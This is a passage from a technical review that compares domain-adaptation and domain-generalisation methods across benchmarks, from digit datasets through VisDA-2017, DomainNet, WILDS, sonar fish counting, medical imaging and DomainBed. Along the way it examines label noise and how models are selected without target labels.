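Choosing a design by its results on digits can also mean rejecting one that works better on other images. Attaching DANN's domain classifier to the class probabilities lowers accuracy by about 25 points on MNIST-M, but raises it from 65.7% to 67.2% on the object pictures in Office-Home.

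### Does MNIST to USPS give a better ranking?

MNIST-M is only one digit target, and Musgrave and colleagues did not test MNIST to USPS. Lalou and colleagues compared seven deep adaptation methods on MNIST and USPS, in both directions, and on Office-31 and Office-Home. Unlike Musgrave and colleagues, they selected settings without using target labels.

In these results, MCC ties for first on MNIST and USPS at 93%, and comes first on Office-31 with 83% and on Office-Home with 66%. The rank correlation between the digit pair and the object sets is about 0.4 for Office-31 and 0.6 for Office-Home. These correlations are more encouraging for digits, but with only seven methods, chance is an unlikely explanation only when the correlation is about 0.8 or higher.

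The different result for MCC makes sense if methods of this kind need mostly correct predictions. Without adaptation, the network of Lalou and colleagues classifies 85% of the MNIST and USPS digits correctly, compared with 58% for MNIST-M in the other experiment.

The same benchmark includes a counterexample, MapOT, an older method that adapts fixed features instead of training a deep network. It uses *optimal transport*, which moves the source points to match the target points with as little total movement as possible. MapOT raises accuracy on MNIST and USPS from 54% to 61%, but lowers it from 65% to 60% on Office-31 and from 56% to 51% on Office-Home. Lalou and colleagues suggest that mapping methods like this one struggle with many classes or with different class proportions. Digits have only ten classes, so results on them can't show whether a method struggles with many.

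### From one digit pair to another

Results can fail to carry over even when the ten classes stay the same. *Coupled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Liu and Tuzel, 2016) introduced CoGAN, which trains one image generator for each domain. The generators share all their layers except the last, so the same random input should produce the same digit in both styles. The discriminators also share their later layers, and a classifier attached to those layers is trained on the source labels.

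With the sampled protocol, CoGAN averaged 90.2% over the two directions between MNIST and USPS, while the best earlier method in the comparison averaged 64.0%. Tzeng and colleagues could not get CoGAN to converge from SVHN to MNIST and concluded that those domains were too different for coupled generators. Their failure is weaker evidence than a failure by CoGAN's inventors, Liu and Tuzel, who might have found settings that worked. But Liu and Tuzel had warned that the method would fail if the domains had no shared high-level representation.

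Results in *Causal Generative Domain Adaptation Networks* (2018) suggest that a generator has little to learn to get from MNIST to USPS. The paper's model, which scores 95.9% on this pair, can also draw digits from an imaginary domain halfway between the two, and these are slightly larger than MNIST's and slightly smaller than USPS's. Learning to resize digits doesn't show that a method can handle the colours, shadows and neighbouring digits in images of house numbers.

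Those differences caused problems for self-ensembling. For MNIST to SVHN, French and colleagues first used the shifts and affine distortions that had worked well on USPS, then added the negatives and the brightness and contrast changes designed to match SVHN. The table gives accuracy on SVHN in per cent, and gains in percentage points.

| Augmentation | Source-only | Self-ensembling | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
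| Shifts and affine distortions | 28.7 | 37.5 | 8.8 |
| Brightness and contrast changes added | 62.0 | 97.0 | 35.0 |

The new augmentation improved the adapted model by almost 60 points, matching a target-supervised model at 97.2%. Designing such augmentations by hand is fairly easy when the domains differ in brightness, but it would be harder for two collections of medical scans.

Some of this correction can be automatic. Instance normalisation rescales each image by its own mean and spread, but even this general correction helps on one digit shift and hurts on another. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision* (2019) lists results for VADA, an adversarial method, with and without it. The normalisation raises VADA's accuracy from 47.5% to 73.3% from MNIST to SVHN, but lowers it from 97.9% to 94.5% in the other direction.

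Method rankings on different dataset pairs agree to some extent. French and colleagues list four earlier methods with results on both MNIST to USPS and MNIST to SVHN. The translation method SBADA is the best of the four on both pairs, and gradient reversal is the worst. But the gap between them is much larger on SVHN, where gradient reversal scores 35.7% and SBADA 61.1%. On USPS, all four methods score between 91% and 95%.

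### Digits can also make a good method look bad

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation through Self-Supervision* proposes training a network on an extra task that needs no labels. The network learns to predict whether an image from either domain has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, while also learning to classify labelled source images. Since both tasks use the same features, those features should describe an object's shape in either domain.

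The table compares the method with its own source-only model, with results in per cent. On the small photographs, the network also learns to detect vertical flips and tell which quarter of an image a patch comes from.

| Shift | Source-only | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 94.7 | 96.5 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 92.2 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 75.6 | 82.1 |
| STL to CIFAR-10 | 56.1 | 74.0 |

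Adapting a classifier from SVHN to MNIST by training it to predict image rotation makes it worse. SVHN images often contain pieces of the neighbouring digits at the sides, so the network can work out the rotation from those pieces without learning anything about the digit in the middle. Most photographs of animals and vehicles don't allow this shortcut. The same method adds 18 points from STL to CIFAR-10, but a researcher who tested it only on SVHN and MNIST would have dropped it.

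The patch task has the same problem. On digits, the network can solve it by checking which corner of a patch contains a white stroke, so the digit experiments omit it. On STL to CIFAR-10, adding the patch and flip tasks to rotation raised accuracy from 65.6% to 74.0%.

### Self-ensembling on VisDA-2017

The best evidence that results on digits predict results on other images is the self-ensembling method of French and colleagues, which was tested on digits and other small images. It also won the image classification track of VisDA-2017, a competition to adapt from rendered 3D models to real photographs, with an average accuracy of 92.8% over twelve classes. *VisDA* (Peng, Usman and colleagues, 2017) reports that the next two teams scored 87.7% and 85.4%. The winners' source-only model scored 45.3% and a model trained with target labels reached 93.4%, so self-ensembling nearly closed the gap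 on this much larger problem.

To get there, French and colleagues made these additions and changes:

- They replaced the small networks, trained from scratch, with a ResNet-152 already trained on ImageNet.
- They used random crops, flips and changes of scale, and for the competition also random rotations and changes of colour and brightness.
- They averaged the predictions for 16 altered versions of each test image.
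- They combined the predictions of five separately trained networks.

Later runs by French and colleagues, which used one network at a time, give an idea of what each part contributed. The table shows average accuracy on the test photographs in per cent.

| Augmentation during training | One version of each test image | Average of 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 77.5 | – |
| Crops, flips and scaling | 91.2 | 92.3 |
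| Full competition set | 91.1 | 92.4 |

Crops, flips and scaling account for almost 14 points. With minimal augmentation, the method would have finished behind at least three other teams. The elaborate augmentation designed for the competition made almost no difference, and combining five networks added perhaps half a point. There is no run without ImageNet training, so the pretrained network's contribution is unknown. French and colleagues say that such a network can bridge the gap between domains when augmentation is not enough, which suggests that pretraining mattered a lot.

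French and colleagues also had to change the settings they had used on digits. They lowered the confidence threshold from 0.968 to 0.9 and raised the weight of the consistency loss from 3 to 10. They also dropped the affine distortions, which had given their best results on digits, because on the competition's validation images the distortions made the network confuse cars with trucks.

French and colleagues did carry the basic method over to VisDA, along with the penalty for uneven predictions that they had added to stop self-ensembling from collapsing on a difficult digit pair involving SVHN. They would not have seen the need for the penalty from MNIST to USPS, where a simple version without it or the confidence threshold already scored 98.3%.

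We can't tell from one successful method how often success on digits leads to success on photographs. We would have to follow every method that did well on digits, including those whose failures on VisDA nobody reported.

### The case for testing on digits first

Researchers have good practical reasons to start with digits. Peng and colleagues note that image classification is simpler and takes fewer resources to explore than tasks such as object detection, and a small digit network takes less compute to train than most other classifiers. Researchers can find a mistake in minutes and repeat an experiment with many seeds to measure how much the results vary.

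MNIST to USPS is, however, a poor test of whether code works. A good source-only model already scores about 95%, so a program whose adaptation loss did nothing would still produce a respectable result. MNIST to MNIST-M is a better test because working gradient reversal raises accuracy from about 58% to 94%, so a broken version would be obvious. The expected score depends on the method, though, and correct code for MCC reaches only 63% on MNIST to MNIST-M.

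Digits also allow experiments in which the right answer is known exactly. In *Coupled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Liu and Tuzel made a second domain by converting MNIST digits to negatives. They trained on separate sets of originals and negatives, so the training data contained no matching pairs. They could then compute the true negative of any digit from one generator and compare it with the corresponding image from the other. On average, 96.7% of the pixels agreed. The figure was 77.8% for a single generator with a switch for the domain, because it often produced a different digit in each domain. They also varied the number of shared layers and found that sharing mattered in the generators but not in the discriminators. Nobody could run the same test on photographs and paintings of dogs, because a photograph has no exact counterpart in paint.

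Controlled experiments on digits can reveal why a method fails, and the explanation may apply well beyond digits. For example, researchers found that unequal class proportions harm gradient reversal, first on digits and then on photographs. The evidence for using digits this way is better than the evidence for using them to rank methods by accuracy.

*d-SNE* (2019) proposes a method that uses ten labelled target images per class. On some digit pairs, methods that used no target labels did better, which the paper attributes to digits being easy to separate even without labels. If that is right, a theory that relies on well-separated classes will look more accurate on digits than on images whose classes overlap.

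Digit experiments need little computing power, which also matters to students and to groups without large computers, but this is a weaker argument for using digits than it used to be. Lalou and colleagues needed 244 GPU-hours, or about ten days on one graphics card, for their deep-learning experiments on digits, two object sets and brain signals, including the search for settings. Their 20 older methods took 1,215 hours on ordinary processors for all the datasets, or about 60 hours per method. For the object pictures, they passed each image through a pretrained network once, stored the resulting features, and adapted those. A group that lacks the computing power to train large networks can do the same to test an idea on photographs as well as digits.

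## What do adaptation methods achieve on larger and more varied benchmarks?

On large sets of photographs and drawings, the best adaptation methods raise accuracy by about ten percentage points, even when researchers choose the checkpoint using a score that needs no labels. Gains are less dependable on data from real applications. In WILDS, which collects data from sources such as hospitals, satellites and wildlife cameras, unlabelled data clearly helped on only two of eight datasets. In medical imaging, adaptation usually produces some good models, but they are hard to identify without labels. Researchers who count fish in sonar video found that progress on standard benchmarks did not reliably carry over to their data.

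### What the newer benchmarks changed

The table compares the digit pair with later benchmarks. The sizes of the two office sets come from *Adaptiope*, by Ringwald and Stiefelhagen.

| Benchmark | Classes | Examples | Kind of shift | Labels for choosing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and USPS | 10 | 79,298 | Two collections of handwritten digits | No standard set |
| Office-31 | 31 | 4,110 | Amazon product pictures, webcam pictures, pictures from a better (DSLR) camera | No standard set |
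| Office-Home | 65 | 15,588 | Artworks, clip art, product pictures, photographs | No standard set |
| VisDA-2017 | 12 | 280,157 | Rendered 3D models to photographs | A separate target domain |
| DomainNet | 345 | About 600,000 | Photographs, paintings, sketches, quick drawings, clip art, infographics | Usually target labels |
| WILDS, unlabelled extension | Varies | 2.3 million labelled, 14.5 million unlabelled | New hospitals, cameras, countries, users and others | Separate validation domains |

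Office-31 has more classes than the digit sets but far fewer images. Its DSLR domain has only 498 images, seven of them in the ruler class. At 90% accuracy, the standard error on this domain is 1.3 percentage points, about twice the standard error on the USPS test set.

Peng and colleagues built VisDA-2017 partly because they thought the domain shifts in existing benchmarks were too small. They describe MNIST and USPS as "two very similar handwritten digit datasets", and criticize Office-31's webcam and DSLR pictures for the same reason, since they show the same office through different cameras. They argue that better features and methods had closed these gaps, so "more challenging domain shifts are now needed to drive further progress".

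Larger benchmarks also changed how researchers choose settings for their methods. VisDA-2017 has one source domain, 152,397 renderings of 3D models, and two target domains. Researchers first adapt from the renderings to 55,388 objects cropped from COCO photographs and use the COCO labels to compare settings. They then use the chosen settings to adapt from the renderings to 72,372 frames from YouTube videos, and only the accuracy on those frames counts.

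Using different target domains for validation and testing prevents researchers from tuning on the test labels while still giving them some labels to tune with. It also discourages methods built for one target, because the YouTube frames have a much lower resolution than the COCO crops. Peng and colleagues warn that tuning too closely to one target may lower accuracy on the other. This setup assumes that users have a second, labelled target domain that resembles the real one, which many users will not have.

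### Results on VisDA-2017

Peng and colleagues tested two methods with AlexNet, an older network pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy over the twelve classes, in per cent.

| Target | Source-only | DeepCORAL | DAN | Target-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO crops | 28.1 | 45.5 | 51.6 | 87.3 |
| YouTube frames | 30.8 | 45.3 | 49.8 | 92.1 |

The gains of 14 to 24 points are large, but DAN closes only 40% of the gap on COCO and 31% on YouTube. It also makes the classifier worse on some objects. On the COCO crops, it lowers accuracy on cars from 52% to 32%, while raising accuracy on bicycles from 4% to 47%.

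Source-only baselines vary as much on these benchmarks as they do on digits. In the VisDA-2017 competition, the winning entry, by French and colleagues, started from a source-only model that scored 45.3%, while the next two teams started at 64.3% and 63.2%. Comparing gains would greatly exaggerate the difference between the top two entries, because the winner gained 47.5 points and the runner-up 23.4, but the winner's final score was only 5 points higher.

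### Rankings on DomainNet

Musgrave and colleagues included a smaller version of DomainNet in their 2022 comparison of validators. It has 126 classes and four domains (clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches), which gives twelve shifts from one domain to another. They trained each of ten methods with 100 random settings and averaged the accuracy of the five best training runs.

The table gives these accuracies in per cent, averaged over the twelve shifts. The last column uses runs and checkpoints selected with a label-free validator. The MNIST-M results come from the same experiment.

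| Method | MNIST-M, target labels | DomainNet, target labels | DomainNet, label-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 57.6 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| MCC | 69.0 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| BNM | 63.3 | 59.5 | 58.6 |
| Information maximisation | 63.2 | 59.0 | 58.0 |
| GVB | 78.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| CDAN | 91.6 | 57.3 | 50.3 |
| Gradient reversal | 92.2 | 57.2 | 50.3 |
| MMD | 71.6 | 56.2 | 50.3 |
| ATDOC | 60.4 | 55.2 | 54.5 |
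| MCD | 68.1 | 55.2 | 50.3 |
| BSP | 57.7 | 52.2 | 50.3 |

When runs are chosen using target labels, every method beats the source-only model on average. MCC is the best method on all twelve shifts. It gains 11 points over the source-only model, removing 23% of that model's errors.

In this experiment, the ten methods rank almost the same on DomainNet as on Office-Home, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation between MNIST-M and DomainNet is only 0.27, which could easily be chance with so few methods. Office-Home and DomainNet both contain artworks, clip art and photographs, and all the networks for them started from ImageNet weights, so their close agreement doesn't show that the ranking would hold for scans or satellite images.

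The methods differ more when checkpoints are chosen without target labels. MCC, BNM, information maximisation and ATDOC lose a point or less, while the other six lose their whole gain over the source-only model. Musgrave and colleagues paired each method with the validator that ranked its checkpoints best on average, and for those six it was source accuracy. Source accuracy tends to be highest before adaptation starts, so this validator picks the unadapted model. A user would end up with the source-only model and would have wasted the computing time used for adaptation.

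These label-free results are slightly optimistic, because Musgrave and colleagues chose the pairings of method and validator using target accuracy on the object sets, including DomainNet. The pairing also affects whether digits are a useful trial. With the validator that works well for it on DomainNet, MCC scores 49.9% on MNIST-M, 8 points below the source-only model, so someone who tried that pairing on digits would probably have rejected it.

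### What cleaning Office-31 changed

Errors in the test labels can hide part of what adaptation achieves. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen looked at 14 adaptation papers from CVPR 2020, a leading computer vision conference, and found that 78% of them reported results on Office-31. They then went through its 2,817 Amazon pictures by hand and found several kinds of fault:

- Some labels are simply wrong, such as a laptop labelled as a backpack. Other pictures show only an icon for an extended warranty.
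- Many pictures contain several of the 31 objects but have one label. A picture labelled "computer" may show mostly a monitor.
- Some classes mean different things in different domains. Amazon's bike helmets include motorcycle helmets, and its desk chairs include other kinds of seat.
- 71 pictures are exact duplicates.
- Some product pictures show the object in a real room, which gives the source-trained model a view of the other domains.

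They replaced 834 of the pictures, or 30%, with new ones from Amazon, and left the webcam and DSLR pictures unchanged. They then ran four adaptation methods on both versions. The table shows each method's accuracy, in per cent, when adapting from webcam to Amazon pictures.

| Method | Original | Cleaned | Gain, original | Gain, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 63.9 | 74.1 | – | – |
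| RSDA-MSTN | 78.3 | 93.0 | 14.4 | 18.9 |
| RSDA-DANN | 75.4 | 90.5 | 11.5 | 16.4 |
| CAN | 75.1 | 90.9 | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| SymNet | 72.0 | 89.2 | 8.1 | 15.1 |

Cleaning raised the adapted models' scores by 15 to 17 points and the source-only model's score by 10, so the measured gain from adaptation grew, nearly doubling for SymNet. Before cleaning, an adapted model that correctly recognised the monitor in a picture labelled "computer" was marked wrong. Accuracy on the computer class rose from 37% to 94% with RSDA-MSTN, the best of the four methods.

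The order of the methods changed only a little, with RSDA-MSTN still first and the third and fourth methods swapping places on the average over all six shifts. But every method scored 4 to 5 points higher on the cleaned version, more than the difference between the best and worst methods, so a paper that mixed results from the two versions would give a badly misleading ranking.

When the Amazon pictures were the source, cleaning them made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. From Amazon to webcam pictures, for example, RSDA-MSTN's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.2%. Networks can learn despite some wrong labels, and removing pictures of products in real rooms probably made the shift between source and target a little larger.

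Some of the improvement may come from easier pictures rather than correct labels, because people who choose replacements by hand tend to pick clear ones. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen tried to match the original pictures, and the similar results with Amazon as the source suggest that they mostly succeeded. Relabelling the original pictures would better isolate the effect of correct labels, but it wouldn't work for pictures that fit none of the classes, such as one of a warranty icon.

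VisDA-2017 has similar faults. Some pictures labelled as cars show trucks, and others show a horse or motorcycle in front of a car. A ResNet-101 trained and tested on the real pictures used for validation reaches only 95.8% accuracy. The same network exceeds 99% within each domain of Adaptiope, a dataset that Ringwald and Stiefelhagen built with more careful labelling. Higher scores near the top of the VisDA ranking may therefore partly reflect better agreement with doubtful labels, as on USPS.

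Adaptiope has 123 classes, each with 100 product pictures, 100 pictures from customer reviews and 100 renderings. A source-only ResNet-50 trained on the renderings and tested on the customers' pictures scores 2.0%, barely better than guessing. CAN, which repeatedly clusters the target images and brings the features of matching classes together, scores 60.7%. With the larger ResNet-101, the source-only model scores 2.2% and CAN 63.1%, so a larger backbone does not always shrink the gain from adaptation. However, the renderings have no surface textures, and the source-only model might have done better with augmentation designed to compensate.

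### Unlabelled data on WILDS

The shifts in WILDS come from practical problems. In Camelyon17, for example, researchers train a network to recognise tumours in tissue samples from three hospitals, choose its settings using samples from a fourth, and test it on samples from a fifth. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets. It kept the original labelled data and test sets, so results with and without the extra data are comparable.

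They compared a source-only model with methods that use unlabelled data. They tried ten random settings for most methods on each dataset and chose among them using labelled data from the validation domains. The table gives the best method for each dataset. The last column shows how the source-only model does when it also trains on the "unlabelled" data with its true labels, where these exist.

| Dataset | Task and shift | Source-only | Best with unlabelled data | With the true labels |
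|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Tumours, new hospital | 82.0 | 91.4 (SwAV) | – |
| FMoW | Land use, later years | 34.8 | 37.8 (Noisy Student) | 58.7 |
| iWildCam | Animal species, new cameras | 32.2 | 32.1 (Noisy Student) | 44.0 |
| PovertyMap | Household wealth, new countries | 0.49 | 0.45 (SwAV) | – |
| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads, new fields | 50.5 | 49.3 (Noisy Student) | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Biological activity, new molecules | 28.3 | 27.5 (Noisy Student) | – |
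| CivilComments | Toxic comments, demographic groups | 66.6 | 66.9 (Pseudo-Label) | 69.4 |
| Amazon | Star ratings, new reviewers | 54.2 | 53.9 (masked language model) | 56.4 |

Higher is better in every row, but the rows use different measures. For example, the FMoW score is the accuracy in the world region where the model does worst, and the PovertyMap score is a correlation.

Adaptation methods clearly improve results only on Camelyon17 and FMoW. On FMoW, the improvement closes just 13% of the gap to a model trained with the true labels, so the unlabelled images contain much more useful information than the methods extract. On the two text datasets, even the true labels add only 2 to 3 points, so an adaptation method has little to gain.

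Augmentation matters here, as it does for digits. On Camelyon17, it raises the source-only model's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, a larger gain than SwAV then adds. The augmentation includes random colour changes, which imitate the different stains that hospitals use on tissue.

Many of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet or, for text, on a large collection of books and web pages, but they still did much worse on the target than on the source. Sagawa and colleagues suggest combining pretraining with other techniques.

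### Why did the same methods work on DomainNet?

Sagawa and colleagues also ran their code on DomainNet, adapting from photographs to sketches, to check whether coding mistakes could explain the methods' failure on WILDS. The next table compares the results, in per cent.

| Method | DomainNet | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 35.9 | 82.0 | 34.8 |
| CORAL | 33.6 | 77.9 | 34.1 |
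| Gradient reversal | 39.4 | 68.4 | 34.6 |
| Pseudo-Label | 36.1 | 67.7 | 33.7 |
| FixMatch | 50.2 | 71.0 | 32.1 |
| Noisy Student | 39.7 | 86.7 | 37.8 |
| SwAV | 38.2 | 91.4 | 36.3 |

On DomainNet, every method except CORAL improves on the source-only model, so the code works. FixMatch gains 14 points there but loses 11 on Camelyon17, so a hospital that chose it for its DomainNet score would get a worse tumour classifier than the source-only model.

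FixMatch trains the network to give a heavily altered copy of each target image the same label it predicts for a lightly altered copy. It does this from the start of training, when many predictions are wrong. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that FixMatch may do poorly because these labels constantly change. Noisy Student first trains a teacher fully on the source, then uses it to label all the unlabelled images. A student trains on the source and the newly labelled images, then becomes the next teacher. SwAV avoids the problem of changing labels because it uses no predicted classes. Before the network sees any labels, SwAV trains it to put altered copies of the same image in the same cluster.

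On iWildCam, no method beat the source-only model, even with four times as many unlabelled pictures as labelled ones. The unlabelled pictures came from additional cameras rather than the target cameras. Sagawa and colleagues also note that the cameras differ from one another, whereas earlier successes with FixMatch used labelled and unlabelled images from the same source. About 13% of the unlabelled pictures show species that do not occur in the labelled data, so a method that trains on its own predictions must mislabel or ignore each one.

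Other failures come from the type of data. FixMatch, Noisy Student and SwAV all need altered copies of each example that keep its correct label. A cropped photograph of a dog can still be labeled "dog", but nobody has an equally reliable way to alter a molecule. In PovertyMap, the task is to predict a number, so there are no classes to assign as pseudo-labels.

Model selection may also explain part of the contrast. On DomainNet, Sagawa and colleagues chose settings using target labels, a common practice that they say overestimates real performance. On WILDS, they used data from other domains instead. It is unclear how far FixMatch's 14-point gain would fall under the WILDS approach.

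### Counting fish in sonar video

Fisheries managers along the Pacific coast of North America use underwater sonar to count salmon. A fish in these videos is often a faint smudge, visible only because it moves, and the background and the size of the fish vary from river to river. Experts still check most of the video by hand, so labeling video from a new river is expensive.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Real World* (Kay, Stathatos and colleagues, 2023) tested recent adaptation methods on a sonar task. It found that progress on standard benchmarks did not necessarily carry over to sonar, and that researchers had often chosen models in unrealistic ways. It also found that more complex methods worked better than simpler ones.

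Much of the same team then examined why published results had been so encouraging. In *Align and Distill*, Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024) rebuilt five methods for *object detection*, in which a network must find objects as well as name them. They gave the source-only and target-supervised models the same network and training settings as the adapted ones. Earlier papers had reported adapted models that beat target-supervised ones. In this comparison, none of the existing methods did, and many did not beat the source-only model.

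One of the three tests in *Align and Distill* adapts object detectors from video game images to street photographs. On that test, only the paper's new method, ALDI++, beat the source-only model. It scored 5.7 points higher than the best earlier method in AP50, which counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true box sufficiently. ALDI++ resembles self-ensembling, but it starts from a source model trained with strong augmentation.

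On the sonar fish test, which transfers between two parts of Alaska's Kenai River, the lead was much smaller. It is given as 0.6 points in the abstract but 2.0 in the list of contributions. The methods' ranking also changed from test to test, so a method's rank on street scenes is a poor guide to its rank on sonar.

The fish labels are also a problem. Van Horn, Stathatos and colleagues (*CFC26*, 2026) relabelled the video from the Kenai Channel, the target in that test, and found 55.1% more fish tracks than the original 2022 dataset had. If the adaptation test uses the original labels, it penalises a detector for finding fish that the annotators missed. A difference of one or two points would then be very weak evidence that one method is better than another.

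Van Horn and colleagues report that models with good results on the 2022 dataset performed worse when the team deployed them, and that the drop was larger at rivers less like the training river. They then measured how much labels from the target river help, using detectors trained without any adaptation method. The error below is the total miscount divided by the true number of crossings.

- At the Mad River in California, labels from the river cut the error from 0.80 to 0.33. Most of that loss comes from the shift, so adaptation might recover some of it.
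- At the Eel River, also in California, the error was still 0.80 when training included labels from all the rivers, and it reached 1.0 under several other training conditions. The fish there are small and far from the sonar, so even an adaptation method that did as well as local labels would leave a very large error.
- At two Kenai sites, the error was below 0.07 with or without local labels, so there was almost nothing to gain.

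These results come from single training runs, and the Eel has only 27 video clips, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Counting error can also hide a failure, because managers need to know how many more fish swim upstream than downstream. Suppose 60 fish go up and 40 go down, and a model counts 40 in each direction. It has missed 20 of 100 crossings, an error of 0.20, but its net count is zero when the true figure is 20 upstream. At the Chemainus River in British Columbia, the model with the lowest counting error, 0.39, underestimated net movement in the main direction by 100%.

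### Medical images from adaptation to the final choice

The August 2026 study by Xiong and colleagues follows the whole process a hospital would go through, including choosing one model to use. It covers nine datasets and eleven shifts: five between collections of brain scans, four between collections of chest X-rays, and two between ways of imaging the retina. Xiong and colleagues trained over 80,000 models with ten adaptation methods and used 13 label-free validators to choose among them.

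The measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on sick and healthy people, so guessing scores 50%. Averaged over the eleven shifts, the best adapted model reached 84.5%, close to the 87.5% of a model trained with target labels. The model picked by the best validator for each shift reached 78.2%.

The table shows how this affects the adaptation gain for one shift, between two collections of brain scans called ADNI-1 and ADNI-2. The task is to recognise Alzheimer's disease. Each row uses one rule to choose both a source-only checkpoint and an adapted one, and gives their accuracy on ADNI-2 in per cent. The table includes the eight label-free rules that chose the best adapted models.

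| Rule for choosing | Source-only | Adapted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels | 88.2 | 93.2 | 5.0 |
| DEV with normalised weights | 80.9 | 85.7 | 4.8 |
| Source loss | 81.2 | 84.4 | 3.2 |
| DEV | 78.0 | 84.4 | 6.4 |
| Information maximisation | 84.2 | 83.2 | −1.0 |
| Nuclear norm | 84.7 | 81.8 | −2.9 |
| ClassAMI | 80.9 | 81.0 | 0.1 |
| SND | 73.9 | 80.7 | 6.8 |
| MCC score | 84.2 | 80.4 | −3.8 |

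When target labels are used to select the models, adaptation adds 5 points. With three of the eight label-free selection rules, the selected adapted model is worse than the selected source-only model. The largest label-free gain, 6.8 points with SND, comes from the selection of an unusually poor source-only model. With the best label-free rule for each, the source-only model scores 84.7% and the adapted model 85.7%. Scores vary by several points between splits of the data, so even this one-point gain is doubtful.

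Choosing a good model remained a problem with newer networks. In adaptation from X-rays of adults to X-rays of children, the best validator's choice fell 10.6 points short of the best available model when both used a ResNet-50. The gap was still 6 to 8 points with three other architectures, including a vision transformer.

One of the two remedies Xiong and colleagues tried was to average the predictions of models chosen by all the validators. This did about as well as the best single validator, at 78.0%, without requiring anyone to know which validator was best. But on one of the chest X-ray shifts, too many of the averaged models were bad, and the average reached only 55.1%, compared with 74.9% for the model chosen by the best validator.

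The other remedy is to label a few target images and choose the model that does best on them. With 25 labelled brain scans, or 5% of the images in the other collections, the average rose to 79.5%. With the fewest labels, five scans or 1% of the images, it was 74.8%, which is worse than averaging without labels. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the labelled images came from the same set used for the final score.

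Better selection would not be enough for the two retinal shifts, where the task is to recognise glaucoma. Even the best adapted models reached only 65.6% and 67.4%.

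## What should a benchmark of distribution shift contain?

A benchmark of distribution shift should contain several shifts that make classifiers fail in different ways, with a separate score for each. It should also separate methods that use unlabelled target images from methods that use no target data. On DomainBed, a widely used collection of seven datasets, ordinary training does about as well on average as eight methods designed for unseen domains. But the average hides the fact that all nine methods score about 10% on one set of coloured digits, where random guessing would get 50%.

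### Adapting to a target and working on an unseen one

A post office can use images of its unread envelopes to adapt a digit classifier to them. A company that sells digit readers to post offices it has never visited has no such images, so it needs *domain generalisation*, which means training a model to work on a new domain without seeing any data from it. The training images usually come from several labelled domains, so that training can favour patterns that hold in all of them.

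Success at adaptation is not evidence of this second ability, because an adaptation method corrects for the differences in the target images it is given. ADDA, for example, trains an encoder for USPS on USPS images, and there is no reason to expect that encoder to work on house numbers.

Gradient reversal can run without target images if its domain classifier learns to tell the training domains apart. The network then removes the differences among those domains, but a new domain may differ in some other way. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) found that features matched across the training domains often fail to match on an unseen one.

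The table compares gradient reversal in the two settings. The adaptation results come from experiments by Musgrave and colleagues, and the others come from DomainBed. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Dataset | Setting | Ordinary training | Gradient reversal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | Adaptation | 62.6 | 65.7 | +3.1 |
| Office-Home | Unseen domain | 67.5 | 65.4 | −2.1 |
| DomainNet | Adaptation | 50.3 | 57.2 | +6.9 |
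| DomainNet | Unseen domain | 41.2 | 38.4 | −2.8 |

The method helps when it has target images but hurts otherwise. The comparison is rough because the adaptation experiments used one source domain at a time and a smaller version of DomainNet, and they chose models using target labels.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed because papers on domain generalisation used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing models. For each dataset, DomainBed hides each domain in turn and trains on the rest. The baseline is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which is ordinary training on images pooled from the training domains.

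The table gives average accuracy on the hidden domains, in per cent. The last column shows the range of the eight specialised methods.

| Dataset | What changes between domains | ERM | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label | 52.0 | 51.5–52.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0 | 97.9–98.1 |
| VLCS | Collection the photographs come from | 77.4 | 76.7–78.7 |
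| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 85.7 | 82.8–86.0 |
| Office-Home | Artworks, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 67.5 | 65.4–69.0 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 47.2 | 46.1–49.3 |
| DomainNet | Six styles of picture | 41.2 | 33.7–41.8 |
| Average | | 67.0 | 65.5–67.2 |

The best specialised method leads ERM by 0.2 points on average. ERM also beat the best published result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found for each of four datasets. They attribute this to a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, for Rotated MNIST, more digits, but say rival methods might improve as much with the same changes. The later conference version, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), lists a newer method with 87.8% on PACS, but ERM still has the best average across the datasets.

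Rotated MNIST has six domains, with digits turned by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees. ERM scores about 99% when the hidden angle lies between two training angles, and 95.6% and 96.7% at the two ends, which lie outside the range of training angles. All nine methods are within 0.2 points of one another, too close to rank. Rotating the training digits at random would probably close most of the remaining gap, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz forbid this because it uses knowledge of how the test was made. They also give each domain its own digits. The usual version turned the same 1,000 digits to every angle, so the test digits also appeared in training at other angles.

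They compare three rules for choosing settings:

- Hold back some images from every training domain and pick the model with the best accuracy on them. ERM then averages 67.0%.
- Hold back one whole training domain at a time, and pick the settings that do best on the domains left out. ERM averages 63.8%.
- Use labels from the hidden domain, which is oracle validation. ERM averages 68.9%. Each method gets only 20 looks at these labels and may not use them to decide when to stop training.

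The second rule seems closest to the real task because it simulates meeting a new domain. But ERM scores 3 points lower under this rule, and Colored MNIST alone accounts for about 2.5 of those points.

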